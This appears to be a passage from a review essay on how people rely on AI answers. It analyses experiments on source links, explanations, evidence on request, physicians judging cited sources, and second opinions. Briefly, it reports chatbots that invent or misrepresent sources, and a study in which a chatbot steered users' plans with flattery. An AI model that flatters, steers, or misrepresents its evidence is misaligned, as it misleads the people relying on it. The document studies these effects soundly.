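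Some people must therefore have learned something from the links. Averaged over replies with and without an explanation, people accepted 80.5% of wrong answers without links, 75.8% of those with links they didn't open, and 63.0% of those with links they opened. If the people who clicked were the ones who already doubted the answer, the rest should have accepted more than 80.5%. They accepted fewer, so even unopened links may have put people off wrong answers, though the gap is small enough to be chance. People can learn something from a link's address without opening it. For example, Theta wrongly said that our eyes do not have more than a million moving parts, but the address of a link below that answer included the words "over 2 million working parts".

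The experiment's findings about links also depend on the quality of those links. The researchers collected them from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that all of them were real and relevant and that most seemed accurate. But *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that chatbots can misrepresent the sources they cite or invent sources. Bad links may do harm, because Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with randomly chosen citations more than answers with none, though less than answers with relevant ones.

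### Explanations that contradict the answer

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, which is about half. Another explanation said that skin contains more water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. None of the explanations for right answers did this.

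People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. So the contradictions made some people doubt the answer, but people still accepted most of the answers with contradictory explanations. This comparison is weaker than the others in the experiment because the contradictions arose by accident in three particular questions, and people may have found those three answers less believable for other reasons.

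In August 2025, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* removed that uncertainty by deliberately putting contradictions into both right and wrong answers. It gave the same kind of task to 604 people, who agreed with 85% of the consistent replies and 62% of the contradictory ones, so contradictions do make people rely less on a system. But this helps only if contradictions occur mainly in wrong answers, because a contradiction in the explanation of a right answer gives people a reason to reject it.

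An answer's length may also affect whether people notice a contradiction in it. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people to judge a language model's answers to reasoning problems. To create the wrong answers, they changed the conclusion but not the reasoning, so the two no longer matched. People caught an estimated 54% of these errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. There were only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, so the difference may come from the particular problems. If it is real, it counts against making the first answer as short as possible, because people need to see some reasoning to notice that the conclusion does not follow.

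When an explanation contradicts its answer, the contradiction can warn people of an error, and a system that withholds the explanation until someone asks also withholds that warning. The loss would have been small in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because most of the faulty explanations were consistent and, on balance, explanations made people accept more wrong answers. The replies came from 2024 models, and newer models presumably make fewer mistakes as obvious as the one about Brazil. If so, contradictions would expose fewer of the remaining errors, because more of the wrong explanations would be consistent, the kind that people in the experiment accepted 83% of the time.

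## Evidence one click away: a fact-checking experiment

Most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source link, which would have taken them to another website. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to open. They asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims and put two short documents on the same page, behind buttons that showed the text with one click. This is close to the "show me the evidence" request in the 2021 proposal, except that the system had chosen the documents beforehand.

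### The windmill claim

The claims came from professional fact-checking websites. The system ran on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open language model. One claim was that a windmill could turn until it fell apart without ever producing as much energy as it took to build. The system correctly judged this false, with 31% certainty.

One of the two documents was an extract from an article about an internet meme. The meme quoted a Canadian professor as saying that windmills never produce as much energy as was put into them. It left out his point that a windmill on a good site could do so within three years, though one on a bad site might never do so. The other document was a single sentence stating that a turbine does not appear to take more energy to build than it produces in its working life.

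Warren and colleagues randomly put people into three groups of about 70, which differed in what appeared under the verdict:

- **No explanation:** one sentence repeated the verdict and the certainty.
- **Verdict explanation:** three numbered points told people how the evidence supported the verdict, for example that a good site repays the energy within three years.
- **Uncertainty explanation:** three numbered points listed the pieces of text that had raised or lowered the system's certainty.

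The uncertainty explanations could be hard to follow. In the windmill case, the explanation listed the article's headline, which denied that the professor had made the remark, as a reason for more certainty. It also listed a few words from the same headline as a reason for less certainty, because out of context they matched the claim. One participant found the system "very contradictory and confused" on some claims.

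The certainty score is not the probability that the verdict is right. The researchers based it on how evenly the model spread its probability over three labels: true, false and not enough information. They measured this with entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃),

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the three labels. Entropy is 0 when the model puts everything on one label and about 1.10 when it gives all three the same probability. A model that puts 90% on "false" and 5% on each of the others has an entropy of 0.39. Higher entropy means lower certainty, but a model can be very certain and wrong.

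People had to imagine their job was to publish assessments of claims. For each claim, they had up to five minutes to choose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research". They then ticked the kinds of information they had based the choice on. They were told to set aside what they already knew and to assume the documents were reasonably reliable.

### Who opened the documents

Of the 208 people, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The share of people who opened every document was 83% in the group without explanations, 55% in the group that got uncertainty explanations, and 57% in the group that got verdict explanations.

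Explanations led about a quarter of people to leave at least one document closed. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations made people less likely to ask for more.

People can open a document without using it to decide. Participants said they had relied on the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, the explanation in 51.8%, the verdict itself in 41.1% and the certainty score in 31.0%, and they could select more than one.

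Even so, Warren and colleagues' participants opened the evidence much more often than Kim and colleagues' participants clicked source links, which they did in about a quarter of the replies that had any. The most obvious reason is that the evidence was a short extract people could read without leaving the page or searching a long article for the relevant part. The wording of the task probably helped too. People were supposed to be checking claims before publication, the instructions listed opening the evidence as an optional step, and after each claim they were asked whether they had used it. Anyone who skipped the evidence on the first claim would have learned from that question that it was expected to matter.

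The researchers also left out 22 people who had failed more than one attention or memory check. Careless people are presumably less likely to open documents, so leaving them out would have raised the share who opened everything, but not by much. The share would still have been 58% if none of the 22 had opened everything.

Pay does not explain the difference either. Everyone received £4.50, about £9 an hour, however well they judged the claims, so people who skipped the evidence could finish sooner for the same money.

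After a pilot, the researchers changed the task in a way that should have reduced interest in the evidence. They had first asked people whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. The three people who tried this version often read the documents and ignored the AI system because they didn't need it. The researchers wanted to study how people used the system, so they asked instead whether its verdict was usable and added the five-minute limit. Two more people tried the new version and paid more attention to the system. Despite this change, most people in the main experiment opened everything. The pilot was tiny, but it suggests that people rely more on evidence when they answer the question themselves than when they decide whether to approve somebody else's answer.

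Warren and colleagues offer two further reasons. The explanations may have encouraged people to open the documents by referring to them, but the group without explanations opened more. Fact-checking may also feel more important than answering trivia questions, though Warren and colleagues themselves doubt this, because people in an earlier study clicked only about 7% of the time when the questions were about health.

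### Did the evidence prevent overreliance?

| Group | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Verdict explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Everyone | 73.4% | 35.7% |

People clearly had some ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the system's output successfully, whatever explanation they got. They add that explanations do not necessarily cause overreliance when people also have evidence.

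The experiment cannot support the first conclusion because all three groups had the evidence, so nobody knows how often people would have used the wrong verdicts without it. The 38-point gap between right and wrong verdicts is much wider than the five-point gap in Kim and colleagues' experiment when people had only source links, but Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions with surprising answers. Researchers would have to withhold the evidence from some people at random to find out what it contributed.

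A comparison within the experiment looks helpful at first. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, includes an analysis of the decisions in which people said they had used the evidence. They went along with the system in 50% of these decisions and in 64% of the others. But the analysis does not separate right verdicts from wrong ones. When half of the verdicts are right, the formula for correct decisions becomes

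share of correct decisions = 0.5 + (a − b)/2,

where a and b are again the rates at which people accept right and wrong answers. Only the gap between a and b matters. Suppose people who ignore the evidence accept 74% of right verdicts and 54% of wrong ones, which averages 64%. If those who use it accept 60% and 40%, their average is 50%, but both groups make 60% correct decisions. The evidence would have made people more cautious without making them any better at spotting errors. If those who use it accept 75% and 25%, their average is also 50%, but they make 75% correct decisions. The published averages fit both cases.

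The conclusion about explanations has better support, because one group saw no explanations. However, the researchers chose the number of participants to detect medium-sized effects. People used wrong verdicts four points more often with a verdict explanation than without one, and Kim and colleagues had found a rise of about five points when they added explanations to bare answers. This study could easily have missed an effect of that size. Sun also acknowledges that the design doesn't isolate the effect of each type of explanation, because the evidence may have made up for an explanation's weaknesses.

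It is also unclear what people meant when they declined to use a verdict, because choosing "do more research" is not the same as rejecting an answer. The evidence on the windmill claim, for example, said that a badly placed windmill might never repay its energy. Someone could reasonably think that a windmill "could" therefore fail to do so, and want to look further before publishing the verdict "false", without having wrongly rejected a right answer. Likewise, someone who chose more research on a wrong verdict may have been unsure without noticing the error. The researchers asked people for their reason, with "The AI is incorrect" and "More information is needed to make a decision" among the options, but did not report how often people gave each. The 35.7% is therefore a fair measure of overreliance, but the 26.6% of right verdicts that people did not use overstates underreliance.

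The documents were also unusually decisive. For each of the four wrong verdicts, at least one document nearly stated the right verdict. For example, the system accepted a claim that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European football captain who did not wear a rainbow armband at Euro 2020. One document said that he was among many captains who wore normal armbands, and the verdict explanation quoted this sentence as support for the claim. Evidence that a system finds for itself will often be less clear, like the sentence about Saint Anthony. Even with these documents, people still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts, much as Goyal and colleagues' participants had accepted many wrong answers despite a decisive passage.

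The certainty score may have contributed to these mistakes. The researchers had chosen the claims so that high and low scores were equally common among right and wrong verdicts, and the average score was slightly higher for wrong verdicts (57%) than for right ones (52%). The score was therefore useless as a guide, but nobody told the participants. They used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty.

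### Trust and unnamed sources

After the eight claims, people filled in a questionnaire about how much they trusted the system. Those who trusted it less said more often that they had relied on the evidence (a correlation of −0.29), and those who trusted it more said more often that they had relied on the explanations (0.26). Both correlations are weak. Differences in trust account for about 8% of the variation in reported reliance on the evidence.

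Because participants answered the questionnaire at the end, the correlation could mean either that distrust led them to check the documents or that checking lowered their trust. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Another checked first and trusted the system less when its verdict contradicted the documents.

Across all participants, those who trusted the system more also used its verdicts more (a correlation of 0.43), but the published correlation within each of the three groups is negative. These results cannot both be right, because the groups had nearly the same average trust, so one probably has the wrong sign.

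Unlike in Kim and colleagues' experiment, almost everyone opened some of the evidence, including people who trusted the system. A button that shows a short passage may therefore get evidence to users who are not suspicious enough to look for a source. The effect would probably be smaller outside an experiment on checking claims.

The researchers had removed the names of the sources so that familiar outlets would not sway people. Participants complained about this and tried to judge the documents by their format, their language and, above all, their statistics. One participant usually sided with the system if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", even though the documents had no source labels.

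One of the claims shows why this is risky. The system wrongly accepted that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. A document behind this verdict, from a company that sells tea in plastic-free bags, said that a standard tea bag releases 11.6 billion microplastic particles into a cup. In this case the company's name was still in the text, but a reader focused on the large number could miss that the company had a reason to alarm its customers. Evidence on request should therefore come with its source, as it did in the 2021 experiment.

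### Where to put the evidence

Warren and colleagues used the same layout throughout, so they could not measure how much placement mattered. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, compared several layouts. They asked 394 people to write a short essay on a disputed question, such as whether the United States government should provide universal health care, after at least four exchanges with a chatbot. One group saw no sources. The others saw the title, website and a snippet of each source in one of four places:

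- in a list that opened with a click
- on a card that appeared when the mouse rested on a citation
- in a list that was always visible below the answer
- in a sidebar, next to the sentence that cited the source

People moved the mouse over a source 26.7 times on average with the visible list and 24.0 times with the sidebar, but only 3.8 times with the click-to-open list and 5.2 times with the pop-up cards. Accidental movements may explain some of this difference, because a mouse is more likely to cross a card that is always on the screen. In every layout, people opened the original page less than once on average. They did so most often with the click-to-open list (0.85 times) and least often with the pop-up cards (0.32 times), perhaps because the snippet on the card was enough. Ouyang and Narechania also found that students rested the mouse on references more often than they clicked them.

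Keeping sources visible may have a drawback if a column of sources is persuasive in itself. People with the sidebar moved further towards agreement with the position in question than people who saw no sources. But this difference could be due to chance, because He and Liu estimated 72 effects of layout, and three or four would pass their threshold for significance by chance even if layout made no difference. The essay questions also had no right answers, so the experiment did not measure reliance.

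*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), a later experiment with the same four layouts, required 372 people to cite at least four sources in their essays. The pop-up cards made it easy to check a source while writing. But as the chatbot's answers included more citations, people with the sidebar wrote essays that an automated assessment scored higher for critical thinking. Hiding evidence until the user asks for it may therefore work well for one or two documents but less well when someone has to compare many.

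The placement of links and pictures made no detectable difference in a small study of health answers by Gayen, Demner-Fushman and Gupta (2025), *Will Gen Z users look for evidence to verify QA System-generated answers?* Eight student interns each read eight answers, each in a different layout. The links came either after each sentence or at the end, with or without icons, and the pictures ran down the side or across the page. After each answer, the students chose what to do about the health problem. The three who said they did not trust the answers were the only ones who regularly opened links.

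Those three students made the best choice in five of the eight cases, while the other five students did so in 3.2 cases on average. Gayen and colleagues associate studying the evidence with better decisions, but three students are too few to establish this, and those students also spent longer on the task. A fourth student opened 19 links on the first question and none on the rest, and had the lowest score. The researchers wrote all the answers from reliable sources, so the study could not test whether opening links helps people catch errors.

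### Evidence on request in Gemini

Google's chatbot Gemini used to have a feature similar to the 2021 proposal. According to an older Google help page, *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, users could ask Gemini to double-check an answer, and it would run a Google search on the answer's statements. Because the search came after the answer, it could in principle find pages that contradicted the answer. The feature seems to have been removed. The current version of the page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, no longer mentions double-checking, although a regional index of Google's help pages still lists the old title.

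A Sources button remains, below the answer or within it, and opens a side panel of links. Not every answer has one, and Google describes the links as "sources and related content", so a linked page may not be the one the answer is based on. The button also gives users less than the one in Warren and colleagues' experiment did, because the first click only brings up a list of links, and users must click again and leave the conversation to read the evidence. In He and Liu's first experiment, people with a click-to-open list rarely made that second click.

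Users can also type a request for evidence in their own words. But Google warns in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources. Opening the page and checking that it supports the answer is therefore more reliable than asking Gemini where the answer came from.

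## Cited answers in expert work: physicians and researchers

Many of the people in the earlier experiments never opened the evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, prevented this by requiring 46 physicians to judge every cited source before they settled on an answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

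### How the physicians used the system

The physicians worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, for a total of 736 decisions. The answer to one question depended on the difference between two forms of rosacea, a reddening of the face.

The system, CORA, used two language models. The first searched 72 clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook. If it rated the passages it found insufficient to answer the question, it searched again for what was missing, up to three rounds in all. CORA then passed the ten best passages to the second model, Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic can run on its own computers. Llama chose an answer and listed the passages it had used. The researchers drew the test questions only from those for which the first model had rated its passages sufficient, a little under half of the pool, so the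 test favoured the system.

Physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and up to five cited documents, with the relevant sentences highlighted and source names removed. They were told to mark each document "Supports" or "Does not support" based on whether it contained enough information to support CORA's answer, regardless of whether they believed that answer. Then they kept or changed their own answer.

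With CORA, 37 of the 46 physicians did better and one did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and dropped 23 right ones. However, going by the published counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored about five points higher by always following it.

### When a source seemed to support the advice

The cases that matter most are those that RAIR and RSR count, where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

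| | Physician saw at least one supporting source | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

At these rates, in 100 cases where the physician is wrong and the advice is right, physicians end up with the right answer in 77 if they think a source supports the advice and in 34 if they don't, a gain of 43. In 100 cases where the physician is right and the advice is wrong, they give up the right answer in 65 with apparent support and in 8 without it, a loss of 57.

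If the two kinds of case were equally common, apparent support would be associated with more harm than good. In the study, the first kind was 3.6 times as common (171 cases against 48), and the gains outweigh the losses when that ratio is above about 1.3. A more accurate system would raise the ratio further. Average accuracy can therefore rise even while physicians fail to catch most of the errors that appear well supported.

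The physicians had some reason to be swayed by support. Three of them rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where at least two saw a supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the rest. But these percentages also imply that CORA got 24 questions wrong and that 11 of those wrong answers had apparent support, so trusting every supported answer would have meant accepting nearly half of the errors.

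These results don't show that the sources changed the physicians' minds, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the support but grouped cases by the physicians' own ratings of it. A physician who is sure of the right answer will probably read a source for a wrong one more critically and would have kept the right answer anyway, while one who is wavering may both accept the source and switch. That alone could produce the pattern in the table. Nobody saw CORA's answers without sources, and everybody answered alone first, so part of the overall improvement may come from thinking about the question twice. The figures on wrong advice also rest on only 48 decisions, and the 34.8% could plausibly be anything from 17% to 53%.

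A randomised experiment on lay people makes it more plausible that citations have a causal effect. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults AI-written search answers and randomly assigned who saw reference links. The links raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. But Li and Aral measured self-reported trust, not decisions. For physicians there is only a hint in the same direction, from *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, where their satisfaction with answers did not correlate with the objective quality of the citations.

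### How a source can seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues hold that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. That is slightly too strong, since an outdated guideline can support a wrong answer, but usually the source cited for a wrong answer doesn't support it.

Often the source is relevant but, like the sentence about Saint Anthony, leaves out the fact that would settle the question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how common such gaps are. They had 14 models answer 222 questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached accurate quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The best model, GPT-5 mini, had 78.3% of its claims fully supported.

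In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from the 12th week of pregnancy, to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting date. A reader who recognises most of the sentence can easily miss the unsupported part. The claim may still be correct. The missing evidence was usually elsewhere in the text the model had read, and when Zhang and colleagues searched that text again, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1%, so a user who asked for more evidence could often have got it.

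Sometimes the cited pages contain no support for a statement. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, checked the AI summaries that Google showed in September 2026 for 3,611 health questions, and estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of the statements that cited them. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the summary included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. Unlike the physicians' ratings of CORA's sources, the share of supported statements was unrelated to a summary's accuracy. The two results may differ because a summary contains many statements, some of them unimportant, while CORA picked one option.

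Models can also misread a source. Zhang and colleagues found cases of models changing "should" to "must", extending advice for one group of patients to everyone, and treating an association as a cause. These mistakes were much rarer than missing details but may be harder to spot, because the quotation and the claim share almost all their words.

Finally, a model may pick a source because it fits an answer the model already has. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a correct citation, which supports the statement, from a faithful one, which the model relied on. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tests for the difference with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and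 Bhuyan then pasted four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into the plot summary of an unrelated Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although the article on Ledger was still there.

Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of the statements on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set drawn from other web pages. The test shows how the model chooses sources, not that its answers are wrong. But a model that looks for text resembling its answer can find such text even when the answer is wrong. This is a particular risk when users request evidence and the system searches for it only after answering.

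### PaperTrail: showing what an answer leaves out

The physicians had to find the gaps between sources and answers by themselves. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that points such gaps out to researchers who question a language model about scientific papers. It works in three stages:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model goes through the papers paragraph by paragraph and extracts every claim as a short, checkable statement. A program then finds the sentences in the paper that are closest in meaning to each claim and stores them as its evidence.
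2. When the user asks something, one model writes an answer and another splits the answer into claims and evidence.
3. The program selects the papers' claims that bear on the question, and a model pairs them with claims in the answer that mean the same. The program also flags evidence in the answer that resembles none of the selected evidence from the papers.

Clicking a claim in the answer brings up the matching claim from a paper. Blue-green cards beside the answer list the relevant claims it included, red cards list those it omitted, and a bar shows the proportion. Suppose a paper describes a Mars base for 50 people and estimates its cost. If an answer about the plan mentions only the 50 people, the cost should appear on a red card.

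On two test collections, the extraction step found 62% and 88% of the claims it should have. So a claim in an answer can look unsupported only because the program missed the matching claim in the paper, and users can't easily tell when this has happened.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about Mars missions that they did not know well. One draft compared the four papers and the other defended one of them against a critical reviewer. Participants used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface for the other, where clicking a highlighted sentence brought up the source text. The team randomised which interface came first, so this study can give stronger evidence about cause than the physicians' study can. But they excluded 12 of the original 38 participants,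 some because they had rushed and others because the slow system had kept them from using its features.

PaperTrail lowered trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, a statistically significant difference. It did not make people edit more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version).

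The score excludes common words such as "the". Someone who replaces 75 of 300 words scores 0.75. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary interface, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. A researcher who corrects the one false number in a draft gets almost the same score, close to 1, as one who submits the draft unread and unchanged. Nobody graded the final texts, so people who trusted the model less may have corrected its errors even though they did not rewrite more of its text.

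The conditions also made checking difficult, even for participants who had doubts. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per draft, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to respond to a question that wasn't on a prepared list. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable than the ordinary interface, and some found it cluttered.

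### What "more evidence" should return

When a user asks for more evidence, a system could return only passages that support its answer, or it could also return evidence against it. Supporting passages alone are the right response when the answer is correct and the first source was incomplete, as may have been the case with the aspirin claim. When the answer is wrong, they may do harm by making it look better supported, and the user doesn't know which situation they are in.

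The physicians' study suggests an easy remedy, which is to show passages that favour other answers. CORA found ten passages before Llama chose an answer, but it displayed only the ones that Llama listed as used. If another passage favoured a different option, the physician never saw it. For the 15 decisions in which physicians abandoned a right answer for one that appeared to be supported, a passage favouring the right answer would have been the most useful thing to show. PaperTrail's red cards display relevant claims whether or not the answer used them, but they do not separate claims that contradict the answer from claims that only add detail. A system responding to a request for more evidence should show the contradictions first.

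Trust seems to depend on whether the evidence displayed mostly supports the AI's answer or also shows gaps. In Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, three physicians judged 315 cases and preferred a model's reasoning in 84% of them when it used tools and displayed what it had retrieved. They still ranked some of its wrong answers highest. Trust rose in that study, where the evidence mostly backed the model's decision, but fell with PaperTrail, which also displayed gaps. The comparison is loose, because the model may also have reasoned better with tools.

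Si and colleagues tested material from both sides more directly in their fact-checking experiment. When ChatGPT's explanation reached the wrong verdict, people who read it judged 35% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who instead read ten Wikipedia passages. The passages were retrieved for their relevance to the claim, not to support a verdict. When the explanation was right, people who read it judged 87% of claims correctly, compared with 79% for people who read the passages. Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim also reduced overreliance, but people who read these arguments were no more accurate overall than those who read the passages.

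In one of those arguments, ChatGPT was told to argue against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune. It cited proposals for future missions and concluded that more than one had been there. Evidence against an answer should therefore consist of real passages, and when the system finds none, it should report that instead of writing its own argument.

Even real passages have a drawback, because most of the answers they contradict will be right if the system is accurate. In the physicians' study, wrong advice led physicians to change 17 right answers to wrong ones, and right advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers. If contrary evidence had prevented all 17 losses but also stopped one in six of the corrections, it would have done slightly more harm than good. No one yet knows whether contrary evidence would have this effect, but Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment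 that could test it. Right and wrong recommendations would each come with supporting evidence, contradicting evidence, evidence that only matches the topic, or no evidence.

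## Second opinions on request: three experiments

Chanda and colleagues made every physician judge the cited sources. A button makes that step optional, so its effect depends on who presses it and when. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test of such a button, in which the AI system's suggestion itself stayed hidden until the user clicked.

### A button that reveals the answer

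Participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI system suggested which ingredient to remove and offered four replacements, with figures for carbohydrates saved and flavour similarity. It suggested removing the right ingredient for three quarters of the meals, but overlooked the main source of carbohydrates in the rest.

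Each of the 199 participants worked with two randomly assigned designs. In two of the designs the suggestion appeared at once. Buçinca and colleagues built three others to make people think before accepting it, an approach known as cognitive forcing:

- people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button
- people answered alone first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer
- people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion

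Another design offered no AI help at all.

When the AI system was wrong, people followed its advice on which ingredient to remove 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs, a significant drop in overreliance. For the whole decision, including the replacement, the rates were 30% and 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These figures pool the button with the other two forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues give no figures for the button alone and report only that the three designs did not differ significantly from one another. Roughly 44 people used each design, and each of them saw three wrong suggestions with it, so the button could have worked quite a lot better or worse than the other two without the difference being statistically significant.

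They also do not report how often people pressed the button, so even a good result would be hard to interpret, because people can't follow a wrong suggestion they never see. On meals the AI system got wrong, people without AI help picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the forcing designs and 8% for those using the ordinary ones. But over all the meals, people without help were right only 42% of the time, compared with 57% with the forcing designs and 56% with the ordinary ones, because they also missed the good suggestions.

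The forcing designs made people better at handling wrong suggestions but barely changed their overall accuracy, so people must have done worse when the suggestion was right. The published averages imply that in those cases they picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% with the ordinary ones.

Later tests of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most. Adding a second exercise, about what would happen if a step changed, seemed not to help further and may have done harm. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for example with flattery. A warning at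 the moment of steering cut the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the share was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

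None of these later experiments used a button. The button that González and colleagues proposed also has a different purpose, because it lets users who already have an answer ask for something to compare it with.

### A second opinion on every review

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) kept the AI system's answer in view and added a second opinion from another person on the same case. Everyone in the second-opinion groups saw one every time in the first two experiments, but in the third, people saw one only if they asked for it.

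Participants decided whether film reviews of 280 to 300 words were positive or negative, and the reviewers' own star ratings determined the correct answer. Each participant judged the same 20 reviews with advice from a language model that classified 15 of them correctly. The second opinions came from 34 people who had judged the reviews earlier without seeing the model's answers. From these, Lu and colleagues picked the three who agreed with the model most often, three who agreed with it about half the time, and the three who agreed with it least. Each group of participants saw opinions from only one of these sets.

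In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions lowered overreliance and raised underreliance whichever peers they came from. With the peers who agreed most often, overreliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6.1. Because the model had three times as many right answers as wrong ones, people would catch three more errors in 100 decisions but reject between four and five more right answers. At these rates, second opinions would improve accuracy only if the model was right less than about 66% of the time. The measured differences in accuracy were not significant.

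The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the stated source of a second opinion mattered. Some participants were told that the opinions came from another person and others that they came from another AI model, but the opinions were the same human judgments in both cases. The stated source made no clear difference. Overreliance fell significantly in three of the four groups with second opinions, and underreliance rose in all four. Accuracy fell significantly in two groups and did not improve significantly in any.

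### Why disagreement misleads people

A review is either positive or negative, so a second opinion that contradicts a right answer is always wrong. How often this happens depends on how accurate the two advisers are. Let p be the model's accuracy and q the peer's. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The cases where both are right count equally towards p and q, so

share of cases where only the model is right − share where only the peer is right = p − q.

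If the model is more accurate than the peer, most of their disagreements are false alarms, however much their errors overlap. The agreement rates that Lu and colleagues published make it possible to count the false alarms among the 20 reviews:

| How often the peers agreed with the model | Peers' own accuracy | Disagreements when the model was right | Disagreements when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
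| Most often (77%) | 72% | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Half the time (50%) | 52% | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Least often (30%) | 42% | 10.3 | 3.7 |

The peers who agreed with the model least often were less accurate than chance. The 34 people had averaged 64%, but the model was fairly accurate, so those who disagreed with it most were poor judges. No sensible system would offer their opinions, so the groups offered them make second opinions look worse than they need to be. The peers who agreed most often are a fairer test because they were almost as accurate as the model, but their opinions did not improve people's accuracy either.

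There is little sign that a disagreement helped by making people look at the review again and work out who was right. A regression that Lu and colleagues ran on the first experiment implies that a typical participant without second opinions accepted 87% of the model's right answers, and that this fell to 67% when one of the better peers disagreed. For wrong answers it fell from 79% to 55%. Disagreement thus lowered acceptance almost as much when the model was right as when it was wrong, and slightly more of the disagreements were with right answers.

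The time people took also supports this. They spent about five to eight seconds on a review that takes around a minute to read, so most cannot have read it properly. Lu and colleagues suggest that people treated disagreement as a sign of how good the model was in general. This would explain why people accepted the model's wrong answers less often even when the peer agreed with the model. After seeing peers contradict the model on other reviews, they may have trusted it less on all of them.

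### Second opinions behind a button

If the harm comes from seeing a wrong second opinion when the model is right, it might help to show second opinions only to people who doubt the model. The third experiment, with 336 people, showed a second opinion only when someone clicked a "Request" button. One group could request opinions from the peers who agreed with the model most often, another could request them from those who agreed least often, and a control group had no button.

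| | Peers who agreed most often | Peers who agreed least often |
|---|---|---|
| People who asked at least once | 31 (34.0%) | 44 (38.8%) |
| How often those people asked when the model was right | 46.5% | 37.5% |
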